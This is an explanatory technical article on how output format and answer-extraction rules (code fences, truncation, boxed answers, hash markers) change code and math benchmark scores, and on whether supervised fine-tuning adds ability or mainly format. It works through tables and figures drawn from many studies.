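CodeGen's raw outputs produced programs that would not compile or had syntax errors 99.9% of the time. InCoder-6B beat CodeLLaMa-13B by 5 points on raw outputs but trailed it by 16 after truncation. InCoder's developers had trained it to fill gaps, so it tended to stop where the gap ended, while CodeLLaMa-13B had learned mostly from left-to-right text and kept generating. Gong and colleagues say that earlier studies skewed their comparisons by truncating different models' outputs in different ways.

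The models are the same in both columns, so the gains come entirely from output format. CodeLLaMa-34B gained 37.5 points. If someone had fine-tuned it to stop in the right place and scored the raw outputs before and after, the same gain would have looked like a large improvement in programming.

Fences have a smaller but noticeable effect. When Ben-Hamu and colleagues ran the raw HumanEval outputs of Dream 7B Base, the score was about 8% below the one Dream's developers had reported. The model sometimes put its code inside a fenced block, and after they extracted the code, the gap shrank to less than 2%. Dream 7B Base had no instruction tuning, so a model can learn to write fences before SFT, presumably from web pages and documentation that contain them.

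After SFT, a model may still not write its answer in the format a particular extractor requires. Kowalczuk and colleagues ran eight instruction-tuned models on translation tasks between languages such as Python, Java, Go and Rust. Their prompt included an example and told the model to put the translation in a fenced block. They scored the same outputs with four extractors. One only deletes the fences. Another also deletes lines that start with common phrases, such as those introducing the code. A third takes whatever is inside the expected fence, on the assumption that the model followed the prompt exactly.

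The fourth extractor repairs missing fences and gives every line a score. Indentation, brackets, operators and programming keywords add points, while bullet points and phrases that usually open an explanation subtract them. In the `is_prime` example, `return True` gets a point for its indentation and at least one for its keywords. "Here is the solution:" loses 20 points if the extractor classifies it as an introduction.

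| Model | Delete fences | Also delete known openings | Trust the requested format | Score each line |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Codestral | 23.68 | 53.30 | 53.57 | 56.29 |
| Dolphin-Mixtral | 24.43 | 26.02 | 25.25 | 27.53 |
| Mixtral | 15.61 | 21.52 | 5.40 | 23.14 |
| Llama 3 | 11.25 | 17.41 | 0.00 | 17.91 |

The figures are percentages of translations that ran and gave the right output. Codestral, a model built for code, scores slightly lower than Dolphin-Mixtral with the simplest extractor but more than twice as high with the line-scoring one. Llama 3 scores zero when the extractor relies on it following the format, because it tended to put a remark before the code. Average accuracy across all eight models rises from 13.9% with the simplest extractor to 21.2% with the line-scoring one.

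SFT therefore helps a benchmark score most when the training responses use the format the extractor is written to parse. A model that learns to introduce its code with a sentence of prose may score lower, even though users may like the introduction.

### When fine-tuning adds the fences

Zhang and colleagues' models improved with training but their raw score fell, the reverse of the usual effect. They wanted LLaDA-8B-Base, another masked diffusion model, to find and correct mistakes in existing code. They fine-tuned one copy in the standard way, which trains the model to fill in blanks, and a second copy with a corrective method, which also puts wrong tokens into the text and trains the model to replace them.

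Both copies learned from the same 12,000 documents in an SFT dataset for code. The loss could be computed on any part of a document, not only the response, so this was not strictly SFT, but the models could still learn the formatting of SFT data.

The evaluation used 3,184 programs from HumanEval, MBPP, and the versions of each with more tests, HumanEval+ and MBPP+. The researchers had replaced one token in each program so that it failed its tests. In `is_prime`, for example, they might change `n % k == 0` to `n % k != 0`. The models could edit any token in the function body, including blank lines.

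The base model never wrote a code fence. After one round of corrections, 78.7% of the standard copy's HumanEval+ programs and 94.9% of the corrective copy's contained one, compared with less than 9% on the other three benchmarks. Fences were more common on HumanEval+ because every function body in the test began with a blank line and ended with two line breaks, and the fine-tuned models filled that empty space with fences.

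Zhang and colleagues scored the programs once as they stood and once after cutting each at its first fence. The percentages of programs repaired were:

| Model | HumanEval+, raw | HumanEval+, fences cut | All four benchmarks, raw | All four benchmarks, fences cut |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base | 60.6 | 60.7 | 55.1 | 55.1 |
| Standard fine-tuning | 12.6 | 59.8 | 47.5 | 60.0 |
| Corrective fine-tuning | 2.4 | 74.2 | 53.0 | 72.5 |

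The base model scores highest overall on raw programs but lowest once the code fences are cut. An evaluator who looked only at the raw scores would have concluded that both kinds of training damaged the model's ability to repair code. The same rule for cutting fences applied to all three models and removed no code from the base model's programs, so the correction doesn't unfairly favour the fine-tuned models.

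Cutting at the first fence caused its own problem when the models got four rounds of corrections instead of one. The corrective copy now often wrote an opening fence in the blank line at the top as well, so the cut deleted the whole program. This happened to 221 of its 511 HumanEval+ programs, and its score dropped to 37.5%.

A different rule, which deletes the fences and keeps the code between them, raised the score to 70.1%. Some programs still failed because the word "python" from the opening fence remained on a line by itself. Deleting that line too raised the score to 75.6%, compared with 78.7% for one round of corrections extracted the same way, so the extractor caused almost all of the apparent decline.

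The researchers also asked the models to write programs from scratch, but learning to stop did not help with this task. The base model ended only 35 of its 164 HumanEval+ outputs with an end token and relied on stop rules and clean-up for the rest, while the fine-tuned copies ended nearly all of theirs with one. The base model solved 28.0% of the problems, and each fine-tuned copy solved 7.3%. Two further copies, fine-tuned on a different public dataset, solved 12.8% and 9.1%. The evaluator already cut off the base model's extra text, so stopping on time could add little to the score. The training may have harmed the models' ability to write programs, although Zhang and colleagues warn that comparisons with the base model remain sensitive to format.

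On MBPP+, the base model solved 38.1% of the problems when a filter removed only the code fences. A second program that picks out the valid code raised this to 52.9%, but added only 0 to 6.4 points to the fine-tuned models' scores. Removing only the fences would have understated the base model's ability by almost 15 points and made the fine-tuning look less harmful than it was.

### Better completion, worse infilling

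A model that has learned to give complete, self-contained answers may do worse when the task calls for a fragment. Chang, Ho and colleagues (2026) call this the instruction-tuning tax in *Lost in the Flow with Code Talkers*. They compared the base and instruction-tuned versions of seven code models, four from Qwen2.5-Coder and three from DeepSeek-Coder.

In their completion tasks, the model sees the start of a function or class with a docstring that explains what to write. In their infilling tasks, it sees the code on both sides of a gap, with special tokens to mark the parts. All seven models did better on both completion benchmarks after instruction tuning. On infilling, Qwen2.5-Coder did worse in ten of twelve comparisons, and both exceptions involved the smallest model. The 14-billion-parameter version is typical of the larger ones:

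| Benchmark | Task | Base | Instruction-tuned |
|---|---|---|---|
| BigCodeBench-Complete | Completion | 51.8 | 57.5 |
| ClassEval-Completion | Completion | 36.1 | 63.6 |
| HumanEval Infilling | Infilling | 73.3 | 54.9 |
| SAFIM | Infilling | 62.9 | 55.3 |

The largest DeepSeek-Coder model fell from 64.3% to 11.0% on SAFIM while improving slightly on both completion benchmarks. This drop seems more likely to come from badly formatted answers than from lost skill, because a model that can still write whole functions should still be able to write a missing line.

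Chang and colleagues sorted samples of 50 failed outputs by hand, according to the cause of failure. On HumanEval Infilling, unnecessary code caused 10% of the sampled failures for the 7-billion-parameter Qwen base model and 48% for its tuned version. The base model failed 29% of all problems and the tuned model failed 38%. If the samples are representative, unnecessary code caused failures on about 3% of all problems before tuning and 18% after it. This 15-point increase is larger than the 9-point drop in score, so better truncation might remove the whole drop on this benchmark, provided that enough of the outputs with unnecessary code also contained the right line.

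The same arithmetic applies to the 7-billion-parameter model's gain on ClassEval-Completion, from 35.9% to 58.3%. Ordinary language mixed in with the code accounted for 52% of the base model's sampled failures, or about a third of all the problems, but only 6% of the tuned model's failures. Removing that text could explain the entire 22-point gain if the remaining code was usually correct, but this was not checked when the failures were sorted by hand. Meanwhile, another format fault, unnecessary code, grew from 6% to 48% of the failures.

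The third infilling benchmark, ClassEval-Infilling, accepts only an exact copy of the missing line, so a tuned model gets no credit for an equivalent line written in a different style. The seven tuned models' scores fell by about 0.5% to 10% relative to their base models' scores, and these drops may partly reflect differences in style.

The developers of the released models have not published their training data, so Chang and colleagues also ran SFT themselves. They trained the 7-billion-parameter Qwen base model on two public datasets with about 185,000 examples in total, testing it along the way. Its ClassEval-Completion score rose from 35.9% to 50.5% after roughly 3,750 examples, or 2% of the total, and finished at 59.3%. More than half of the gain came this early, which is more consistent with a change in how the model answers than with new knowledge of programming.

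The average over the three infilling benchmarks fell only from 66.1% to about 64.6%, so SFT need not lower infilling scores much. But this run lowered the BigCodeBench-Complete score to 27.9%, while the developers' own tuning of the same base model had raised it from 39.7% to 46.5%. Whether tuning raises or lowers a completion score therefore depends heavily on how the model is tuned.

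## Math benchmarks: how the final answer is marked and read

A math scorer only has to find one number or expression in the model's response. It doesn't run the response, so a stray sentence can't crash it as it would a Python file. But the answer usually comes after several lines of working that contain many other numbers, so the scorer needs a way to recognise it.

### Strict and lenient extractors

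Some math scorers look for GSM8K's four hash signs or MATH's `\boxed{}`, while others ignore markers and take the last number in the response. Here are four invented endings to the Natalia problem, whose answer is 72, with the number that each rule would extract:

| Ending | Hash signs only | Box only | Last number |
|---|---|---|---|
| `#### 72` | 72 | None | 72 |
| `\boxed{72}` | None | 72 | 72 |
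| `\boxed{72}`, then `Check: 72 - 48 = 24` | None | 72 | 24 |
| `Natalia sold 72 clips in 2 months.` | None | None | 2 |

The last-number rule copes with either marker, but it fails whenever the model mentions another number after its answer.

*Spontaneous reasoning reorders language models' gains from chain-of-thought* (2026) scores replies both strictly and leniently. The strict rule accepts only the contents of the last complete `\boxed{}`. The lenient rule uses the box if there is one, and otherwise the answer stated in the text. It also accepts small formatting errors, such as `\boxed{Answer: 12}` or an answer in angle brackets. On GSM8K, it converts a time like 2:00 pm to the hour alone, because the benchmark writes such answers that way. On two of the larger models, the lenient rule disagreed with a completed box in only 2 of 15,474 cases, so this kind of leniency mostly adds answers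 the strict rule missed and rarely changes those it found.

An extractor can also try several markers in turn. On GSM8K, the extractor in *In LLM Reasoning, there is Irrationality on top of Value Misalignment* (Qian and He, 2026) looks for hash signs, then for a box, then for "the answer is", and takes the last number only if all of those fail. Qian and He drew 64 responses to each of the 1,319 test problems from three tuned models, all trained further after SFT (Tülu 3 with reinforcement learning). They prompted the models to write the answer on its own line after four hash signs. The table gives the percentage of responses in which each rule supplied the answer. The last two columns give the actual score and the score if only hash signs had counted, which is the share of answers with hash signs multiplied by their accuracy.

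| Model | Hash signs | Box | "The answer is" | Last number | Score, all rules | Score, hash signs only |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tülu 3 8B | 99.9 | <0.1 | – | <0.1 | 86.1 | 86.1 |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 84.9 | 14.7 | – | 0.4 | 90.6 | 76.9 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 1.6 | <0.1 | 22.0 | 76.3 | 78.0 | 1.2 |

Under the strict rule, Llama would have scored about 1% on a test where it answers more than three quarters of the questions correctly, and Qwen would have dropped from first place to second.

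### A correct 91 marked as 10

*Optimization before Evaluation* (Sadjoli, Siefken and colleagues, 2026) gives an example of the last-number rule failing. In a GSM8K problem, Tom starts with 50 trees, plants 10 a year and cuts down 2 a year. After ten years, 30% of the trees die. An instruction-tuned model with 8 billion parameters, which the paper calls Model D, correctly subtracted 39 from 130 to get 91. Its last sentence was "Therefore, Tom has 91 trees left after 10 years". The scorer took the last whole number, 10, and marked the answer wrong.

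The researchers fixed this without training the model, by using a program that rewrites the prompt with feedback from another language model, GPT-4o, and keeps a new version only if it scores higher on a set of validation problems. The original prompt asked only for a step-by-step solution. The final version also told the model to "highlight the final answer prominently at the end of your response", and the new solution ended with "The final answer is: 91". SFT on solutions that all end with the answer would probably have fixed the same problem.

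On 300 test problems, Model D's score rose from 81.3% to 93.0%, moving it from joint third among five models to first. Adding worked examples to the original prompt, with no optimisation, raised the score to 92.0%. Sadjoli and colleagues don't report how many of the 35 extra problems the model had already solved but been marked wrong on because of how its last sentence gave the answer. The new prompt also asked for precise language and a clear account of each step, which may have improved the working. Rescoring the old responses with a better extractor would have separated the effect of better working from the effect of a more readable answer.

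### Splitting a score by whether the answer is boxed

If a scorer looks for boxes, an evaluator can calculate how much of a gain comes with more frequent boxing. Suppose a model answers N problems and boxes its answer in B of them. Let e be the share of answers it boxes, B/N. Let a be its accuracy on the boxed answers and u the share of unboxed answers that still get credit. The scorer marks aB + u(N − B) answers correct, and dividing by N gives the score:

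S = e·a + (1 − e)·u

If a scorer accepts only boxed answers, u = 0 and the score S is e·a, the share of answers the model boxes times its accuracy on those answers. A model that boxes half its answers and gets 80% of those right scores 40%. If fine-tuning teaches it to box every answer and its accuracy on boxed answers stays the same, its score doubles to 80%.

With the subscript 0 for values before training and 1 for values after it, the change in score is

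S₁ − S₀ = (e₁ − e₀)·a₀ + e₁·(a₁ − a₀) + [(1 − e₁)·u₁ − (1 − e₀)·u₀]

The term (e₁ − e₀)·a₀ is the credit that the additional boxed answers would add at the old accuracy, and e₁·(a₁ − a₀) is the credit added by higher accuracy among boxed answers. The expression in square brackets is the change in credit for unboxed answers.

Raj, Malik and colleagues (2026), in *Outside the Purview of the Reward*, used this split on a model with 30 billion parameters that works in English and eight Indian languages. Their figures describe reinforcement learning that followed SFT, not SFT itself. The "before" model had already been through SFT, and the reinforcement learning rewarded it for correct math answers, among other tasks. These are the results on the 5,000 test problems of MATH, with the scores worked out from the formula:

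| | After SFT | After reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|
| Answers boxed (e) | 55.2% | 91.6% |
| Accuracy when boxed (a) | 91.1% | 92.6% |
| Credit when not boxed (u) | 1.5% | 11.4% |
| Score (S) | 51.0% | 85.8% |

More frequent boxing accounts for (0.916 − 0.552) × 0.911, or about 33 points. With unrounded figures, Raj and colleagues attribute 33.13 of the 34.80 points gained to more frequent boxing, 1.39 to higher accuracy among boxed answers and 0.28 to credit for unboxed ones. Using the new accuracy among boxed answers instead of the old one (0.911) would be equally valid and would put the contribution of boxing at about 33.7 points, so the choice makes little difference here.

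### What the unboxed answers contained

The arithmetic is exact, but it doesn't prove that the model could already solve the problems. The SFT model gave no boxed answer on 44.8% of the test, and the contribution of boxing would still be about 33 points if the model had failed to solve nearly all of those problems. A perfect lenient scorer would have given it between 51%, if the only correct unboxed answers were the few that already got credit, and about 95%, if every unboxed response contained the right answer. Raj and colleagues did not regrade the unboxed answers, and they say the split doesn't establish that those answers were correct.

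Results on harder tests suggest that many of them were. The same SFT model scored 72.9% on AIME 2025, a competition for strong high-school students, but only 48.7% on MATH. (The MATH figure is an average over seven subjects, so it differs slightly from the 51.0% above.) Reinforcement learning raised this MATH average by 36 points, but raised the AIME 2025 score by only 1.5 points and scores on four other sets of competition problems by 1.3 to 5.1. A model that solves nearly three quarters of AIME problems can presumably solve more than half of MATH, so the MATH score probably understated its ability, and the likeliest reason is that answers were missing boxes.

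This evidence is indirect, though, and AIME scores can be unstable. Raj and colleagues first used the wrong SFT checkpoint, saved at the end of the previous pass through the data, and measured a 40-point gain on AIME 2025. With the right checkpoint the gain was only 1.5 points, so the two SFT checkpoints' scores must have differed by almost 39 points.

The 1.5% credit for unboxed answers is hard to interpret because the paper describes the MATH grader in one place as a judge of the final answer and in another as exact matching. If a judge was given the whole reply and still accepted only 1.5% of the unboxed answers, most of them were probably wrong. A program that looked for an exact match in a box would have rejected nearly all of them, whether or not they were correct. Raj and colleagues also removed the model's reasoning before they looked for a box, as the scorer does. Counting boxes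 in the full response instead changes the SFT model's accuracy on boxed answers by nearly five points.

Whether a missing marker signals a missing answer depends on the model and the test. In Qian and He's GSM8K results, Llama was right in 74.9% of the answers it put after hash signs and in 76.5% of those that only the last-number rule could find, so the unmarked answers were just as good. In contrast, *Shared SFT Lessons Across Alignment, Model Organisms, and Toy Models* (2026) reports that some fine-tuned models often never committed to an answer on GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions. Allowing longer responses did not help, so the length limit was not the only cause. The models failed to finish mostly on questions that the base model also found hard, and they did worse than the base model even on the questions they finished.

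This kind of selection also makes accuracy on boxed answers hard to compare before and after training, because the model boxes answers to a different set of problems each time. In Raj and colleagues' study, that accuracy rose only from 91.1% to 92.6%. If the model still boxed every problem it had boxed before, and its accuracy on those rose to 98%, the overall 92.6% would imply about 84% accuracy on the newly boxed problems. The model would then have improved on the old problems by much more than the overall change suggests. A fair comparison would measure accuracy on the same problems before and after training.

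Raj and colleagues did regrade a different benchmark, XQuAD-Indic, in which the model answers questions about a passage in an Indian language. Its score for overlap with the reference answer fell from 36.5 to 17.2 after the reinforcement learning. A grader that tolerated extra prose changed the scores by at most 0.24 points, because the model had begun to answer in English and no extractor could find the expected words. The missing check on MATH matters because a format fault that looks likely there could also explain almost nothing.

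### The same check on other models

*Same Answer, New Box* (Lyu, 2026) compares base models with versions trained by reinforcement learning, mostly on math, with no SFT in between. Lyu scored each stored output with extractors copied from public code, then with a single lenient extractor that accepts an answer in a box or in the text.

On multiple-choice questions outside mathematics, the average gain from base to trained model was 22.5 points with the public extractors, across four pairs of models with 7 billion parameters. With the lenient extractor, the gain on the same outputs was 4.0 points, so 82% of the reported gain came from format. That share was 77% when language models read the responses instead of the extractor. The base models mostly wrote sentences like "The correct answer is B", while the trained models put the letter in a box more often.

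On GSM8K and a 500-problem subset of MATH, however, the base models already boxed their answers in 96% to 97% of outputs with a readable answer, and the share stayed in that range after training. The format gain was close to zero for extractors that read only the box, because training can't add much to e if it starts near 1. A large gain from boxing, like the one Raj and colleagues found, is therefore not typical of MATH in general, but depends on the prompt and how the starting model writes its answers.

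One of Lyu's pilot runs resembled the case that Raj and colleagues leave open. With a different prompt, the lenient extractor found no answer in 45% of one base model's outputs on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge. Format then accounted for only 31% of the reported gain, compared with 86% to 88% for the same pair of models under the two main prompts. Most of the remaining gain came from the trained model stating an answer at all. Counting boxes doesn't show whether a model has started giving answers or has only started boxing the answers it already gave.

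### What is known about supervised fine-tuning

Results for SFT give only some of the figures needed to calculate how much of a gain in score came from format. *Rethinking Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2025) reports how often three models followed the required answer format on GSM8K after training. After ordinary SFT, two of them did so more than 99% of the time, but the third, Qwen3-8B-Base, did so only 79.5% of the time. SFT with tags around the answer raised that to 99.8%. The figures don't include the rate before training, so they aren't enough for the calculation.

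Hassid, Adi and Schwartz (2026), in *Post-training is (Massive) Supervised Learning*, report scores before and after SFT but not how many answers were boxed. They fine-tuned a Qwen2.5 base model with 1.5 billion parameters on about 3.2 million math questions and answers. Its score on the 500-problem subset of MATH rose from 2.4% to 90.1%. They also report a "relaxed" score of 8.7% for the base model. If the relaxed score counts most of the correct answers that the base model wrote in the wrong form, format explains only about 6 of the 88 points gained.

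The remaining 81 points may not all be new ability, because a base model may need a better prompt to show what it can do. But Hassid and colleagues also gave the same training to a network with random weights, which reached 74.4%. That network had no earlier ability to bring out, so SFT on this scale can teach a model to solve such problems. These gains are much larger than the small change in accuracy on boxed answers that Raj and colleagues measured, so it would be a mistake to apply their 33 points to SFT in general.

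### How far better extraction moves scores

The largest rescoring so far covers 3,751 base and tuned models. Hugging Face's *Fixing Open LLM Leaderboard with Math-Verify* (2025) describes what happened when the company replaced the math scorer for its public ranking of open models. The test used 1,324 of the hardest problems in MATH. Each prompt included five worked examples, and a model had to end its answer as they did, with "Final answer is [ANSWER]. I hope it is correct." The old scorer ignored answers in any other form, including boxed ones.

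With the new scorer, Math-Verify, the models solved 61 more problems on average, a gain of 4.66 points. The gains varied widely. On the two algebra subjects, some models gained nearly 90 points. Scores more than doubled for the Qwen models and almost tripled for the DeepSeek models. The DeepSeek scores rose because those models usually put their answers in boxes, which was the wrong format for the old scorer, and five examples in the prompt were not enough to change it.

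Some of the gain came from better grading rather than from finding more answers. The old grader rejected 0.333333 when the reference answer was 1/3 and "k = 1" when it was 1, and it couldn't compare matrices. Math-Verify handles all three cases. Hugging Face thinks algebra gained most because its answers are often sets or matrices, which suggests the grader produced much of the increase. Hugging Face doesn't report separate figures for the extractor and the grader.

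In *Finding Answers in Thought Matters*, Jo, Lee and colleagues (2025) avoid extraction rules by asking the model for its answer a second time, a method they call answer regeneration. They give the model the original problem and its own response, followed by "Answer:", and turn off its step-by-step reasoning so that it replies briefly. The table shows GSM8K scores for three tuned models. One of them, R1-Llama-8B, is a Llama model that DeepSeek fine-tuned on the outputs of a stronger model.

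| Method | Qwen3-32B | Qwen3-8B | R1-Llama-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strict match for a set phrase | 3.3 | 1.7 | 0.0 |
| Flexible match | 33.3 | 19.3 | 69.2 |
| Instruction to use a set format | 93.5 | 88.6 | 54.8 |
| Match for many answer phrases | 89.6 | 91.9 | 63.1 |
| Answer regeneration | 95.0 | 91.1 | 76.0 |

The same model can score 3% or 95% depending on how its final answer is marked and read. Only the method that adds an instruction changes the original prompt, so most of the differences arise after the model has finished its solution. Regeneration gives the best score for two of the three models, but Qwen3-8B scores slightly higher with the list of phrases. With that list, Qwen3-8B also scores higher than the much larger Qwen3-32B.

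A second request may also let the model finish a solution it had left incomplete, in which case the score partly reflects that extra work as well as better extraction. Jo and colleagues tested on MMLU whether it mattered which model gave the final answer. When a 1-billion-parameter model answered from Qwen3-32B's reasoning, the score was 86.9%, compared with 87.1% when Qwen3-32B gave the answer itself. The small model could hardly have worked out so many answers alone, so it must mostly have been finding them in the text. People also checked GSM8K responses on which regeneration and the rules disagreed. Regeneration was right in 16.3% of these cases and the rules in 6.1%, so apparently neither was right in most of them.

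Qian and He accepted only boxed answers on MATH and examined why the scorer rejected the others. Tülu 3 8B left out the box in 4.9% of its responses, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct in 2.6% and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct in 27.7%. The software that converts answers into mathematical expressions failed on fewer than 0.1%. Llama scored 47.0% overall, so about 65% of its boxed answers were correct. If its unboxed answers were correct equally often, an extractor that also accepted them would add 18 points to its score.

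That is probably too generous. The researchers cut off responses at 1,024 tokens, so some may have ended before the model reached an answer. They also sampled at temperature 1, which may have caused some of the responses without a boxed answer to stray from the problem. Llama's score rose to 65.6% at temperature 0 with the same extractor.

In another experiment, Qian and He added "Final answer:" and an opening `\boxed{` after the model's reasoning, so the model only had to fill in the box. Almost every response from Tülu 3 8B then contained a readable answer, and the model's MATH score rose from 65.8% to 68.9%. The box may not account for all of this 3-point gain, because the two runs used different numbers of problems and the second allowed up to 2,048 tokens of reasoning. An evaluator could add the same text for a base model and its fine-tuned version. Both would then have an e close to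 1, so a difference between their scores could no longer be due to one model boxing its answers more often.

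## Step-by-step reasoning: a habit of writing or a new ability

Writing out the working can change a model's answer, unlike putting a box around the answer. A language model takes in everything it has already written before it chooses each token, so once it has written down an intermediate result, it can use that result without working it out again.

Wang and Zhou (2024), in *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning without Prompting*, give an example from GSM8K. Kylar wants to buy 16 glasses. One glass costs $5, but every second glass costs only 60% of that price. PaLM-2 Large, a Google base model, immediately gave the wrong answer, "$60.00". In another response, it worked out the full price of all 16 glasses (16 × 5 = 80), the full price of the eight cheaper glasses (8 × 5 = 40) and the discount on those eight (40 × 0.4 = 16). It then subtracted the discount from the full price to get the correct answer,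 $64 (80 − 16 = 64).

To answer immediately, the model has to do all of this arithmetic in the computation that produces the first digits of its answer, and its number of layers limits how much it can do there. When it writes out the steps, it uses separate tokens for each calculation, and the last one is only 80 − 16. *How Does Chain-of-Thought Supervision Teach Models to Reason?* (Takanami and Pehlevan, 2026) reviews theoretical work that supports this account by showing that written steps can make otherwise difficult tasks efficient to solve.

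Like the 96 in the Natalia problem, the $60 is a wrong answer, so no extractor could have made it score as correct. But PaLM-2 could produce both responses before any fine-tuning, so SFT could raise the score just by making the second kind more common.

### Steps that base models already write

Wang and Zhou found the $64 response without asking for any steps. Their prompt was only "Q:", the question and "A:". Their method, chain-of-thought decoding, starts one response with each of the ten most probable first tokens, then always picks the most probable next token. On the Kylar problem, several of these responses gave 60 in slightly different words. The one that reached 64 began "We can calculate the price", and its first token was the least probable of the ten.

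The method also needs a way to choose among the ten responses without looking at the reference answer. Wang and Zhou use the model's confidence in the tokens of its final answer:

Δ = average over the answer tokens of [ p(most probable token) − p(second most probable token) ]

Δ was 0.029 for "$60.00" and 0.994 for the $64 at the end of the worked solution. On the first 100 GSM8K questions, the response with the highest Δ contained a chain of thought 88% of the time. Choosing by Δ gave 72% correct answers, compared with 44% for ordinary decoding and 37% for choosing the response with the highest overall probability.

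The full GSM8K test gave these scores:

| Model and method | Mistral-7B | PaLM-2 Large |
|---|---|---|
| Base model, ordinary decoding | 9.9 | 34.8 |
| Base model, most common answer in ten samples | 12.9 | 40.6 |
| Base model, chain-of-thought decoding | 25.1 | 63.2 |
| Base model, instruction to reason in steps | 17.5 | 75.1 |
| Instruction-tuned model | 31.2 | 67.8 |

Changing how PaLM-2's response starts recovered 28 points of the 33-point gap between the base and tuned models. With an instruction to reason in steps, the base model outscored the tuned model. Drawing ten ordinary samples helped much less, because the models nearly always began with a direct answer. For Mistral-7B, chain-of-thought decoding recovered about 15 of 21 points, leaving the tuned model about 6 points ahead, compared with 5 for PaLM-2.

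Chain-of-thought decoding helped less on problems that need more steps. When PaLM-2 had to track whether a coin was heads up, the method raised its score from 70% to 94% with two possible flips, but only from 48% to 55% with four. Even when it wrote out the steps, the model often lost track of the coin, and in arithmetic exercises it tended to work from left to right instead of following the order of operations. Wang and Zhou think the model partly learns such tasks from worked examples in the prompt, because it mostly copies the procedure they show.

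### Longer examples in the prompt

Yandex's November 2026 technical report, *AliceAI-Foundation-80B-A3B-Base*, tests newer base models on MATH-500, the 500-problem subset of MATH, using few-shot prompts with worked solutions of different lengths. Longer solutions generally raised the scores, though some models benefited more than others. Yandex used a language model to grade the answers, so more reliable boxing of final answers is unlikely to explain much of the gain.

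On harder problems, worked examples can keep a model's reasoning too short, so Yandex leaves them out. On LiveCodeBench, a set of competitive programming problems, DeepSeek-V4-Flash-Base solved 38.1% of the problems in one attempt when given one worked example, but its scores stayed close to zero without examples. Yandex's own model improved from 50.5% with an example to 60.4% without one. The sampling settings also differed between the two tests, so the example may not account for all of either change.

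These results suggest that a prompt can bring out reasoning that a base model wouldn't otherwise show, but they don't prove that the model learned the habit from ordinary documents. Yandex calls its model a base model, but its training ended with 280 billion tokens of material chosen to develop reasoning and tool use. Some of what SFT used to teach may now be in a model before SFT begins.

### Retraining only the last layer

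Another way to separate style from calculation is to restrict what training can change. A model's internal layers turn the text so far into a list of numbers, h, and a final layer, W, turns that list into a score for each possible next token. *Extracting and Understanding the Superficial Knowledge in Alignment* freezes the internal layers of LLaMA2 base models and trains only an adjustment to the final one:

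scores = (W + ΔW) h

The training target was the next-token probabilities of LLaMA2-chat, a model that had been through both SFT and reinforcement learning. The adjusted layer can make some words more likely than others, but it can't change how the frozen layers combine the numbers in a problem. These are the resulting scores on GSM8K:

| Size | Base model | New final layer | Chat model |
|---|---|---|---|
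| 7 billion parameters | 3.7 | 14.0 | 23.0 |
| 13 billion parameters | 6.6 | 22.6 | 32.4 |

The new final layer raised the smaller model's score by 10.3 points and the larger model's by 16.0, closing 53% and 62% of the gap to the chat models. Ordinary fine-tuning on the LIMA examples raised the smaller model's score to only 5.8%.

In one problem, Toula buys three dozen doughnuts at $68 a dozen, two dozen cupcakes at $80 and six dozen cheesecakes at $55. The base model added the three prices and answered $203. With the new final layer, it multiplied each price by the number of dozens and correctly got $204, $160 and $330, but added them up to $894. The chat model wrote much the same steps and got the correct total, $694.

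The new layer first changed the start of the response from "##", which opens a heading, to "To", which led the model to write "To find the total cost". Across 100 test responses, the base and chat models differed most in about the first ten tokens, and the new layer removed nearly all of that difference. This is consistent with Wang and Zhou's finding that the first token often determines whether a model writes any steps.

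The remaining gap of about nine or ten points is harder to interpret. The researchers attribute it to deeper reasoning, and a change of style wouldn't fix an error like the one in Toula's total. But one layer may not be able to express every change of style, and a good prompt might have closed more of the gap without any training.

### Training data with the mathematics removed

If SFT mainly brings out a habit, it should still help when the training data contain no useful mathematics. Krishna, Naik and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned the base model Llama 3.2 3B on one dataset at a time in *Latent Traits and Cross-Task Transfer*. After training on customer reviews labelled positive, neutral or negative, its GSM8K score rose from 9.78% to 14.59%, which is about 63 more problems solved. Training on Amazon reviews, film reviews or examples of toxic text raised it to about 13%. Training on either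 of two datasets about the relationship between a pair of sentences lowered it slightly.

Krishna and colleagues link the gains to better handling of sentence structure and to less "premature termination", which made the model's chains of reasoning more complete. Learning not to stop too soon would be a change of habit. A language model graded the answers, so the gains didn't depend on the model marking its answers with hash signs.

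The effect is small, however, and may not be reliable. Training on math problems raised the same model's score to 44.96%, a gain about seven times as large. The paper also reports two GSM8K scores after training on Amazon reviews, 12.97% in one comparison and 3.34% in another. That difference is larger than any of the gains from classification data.

In *Reinforcement Learning Restores Reasoning after Corrupted SFT*, Misra, Vinod and Dai (2026) put errors into the GSM8K training solutions before fine-tuning OLMo-2-1B, a small base model. They tried 360 combinations of error type, position and amount. SFT on correct solutions gave a pass@2 of 43.61%, but the average fell to 13.80% when every solution contained an error. The content of the solutions therefore strongly affected the score after SFT alone.

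Part of that fall may come from the final line rather than the reasoning. The scorer checked only the number after four hash signs, and the most harmful data paired correct steps with a wrong final number. A model that imitates this data can get the steps right and still be marked wrong.

Misra and colleagues then gave each model reinforcement learning on the correct GSM8K problems, which brought the average back to about 60% regardless of the errors in the SFT data. They also tried SFT on just eight very short examples, one of which gave the sum of 655 and 115 as 26. After reinforcement learning, this model reached 69.30%, compared with 60.71% for the model fine-tuned on the full set of correct solutions and 35.00% for the model with no SFT.

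Eight wrong sums can't have taught the model how to solve word problems, so they must have helped in some other way. Misra and colleagues conclude that SFT supplies the form and reinforcement learning supplies the reasoning. But the scorer was strict and the model without SFT wrote poorly formatted solutions, so a simpler explanation is that much of the difference may come from whether the model marks its answer properly. The model without SFT solved 80.1% of the problems at least once in 32 attempts, and the other starting points scored less than 10 points higher. With one attempt, the gap was as large as 39 points. Rescoring the responses with a lenient extractor would show how much of that gap came from unmarked answers.

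### Structure or content

Li, Cao and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Can Easily Learn to Reason from Demonstrations*, ask which features of a worked solution matter. They started from Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct, which was already instruction-tuned, so their results concern further SFT. The training data were 4,618 long solutions in which another model checks its work, drops approaches that fail and tries others. The researchers damaged these solutions in different ways, and averaged the resulting scores over four math tests:

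| Training solutions | Average score |
|---|---|
| None (the starting model) | 56.7 |
| Correct | 66.3 |
| Solutions with wrong final answers | 63.1 |
| 70% of digits replaced at random | 62.0 |
| All digits replaced at random | 2.7 |
| Words such as "wait" and "but" removed | 63.0 |
| Steps shuffled | 56.1 |
| Steps deleted, final explanation kept | 49.5 |
| Steps replaced with steps from other problems | 44.5 |

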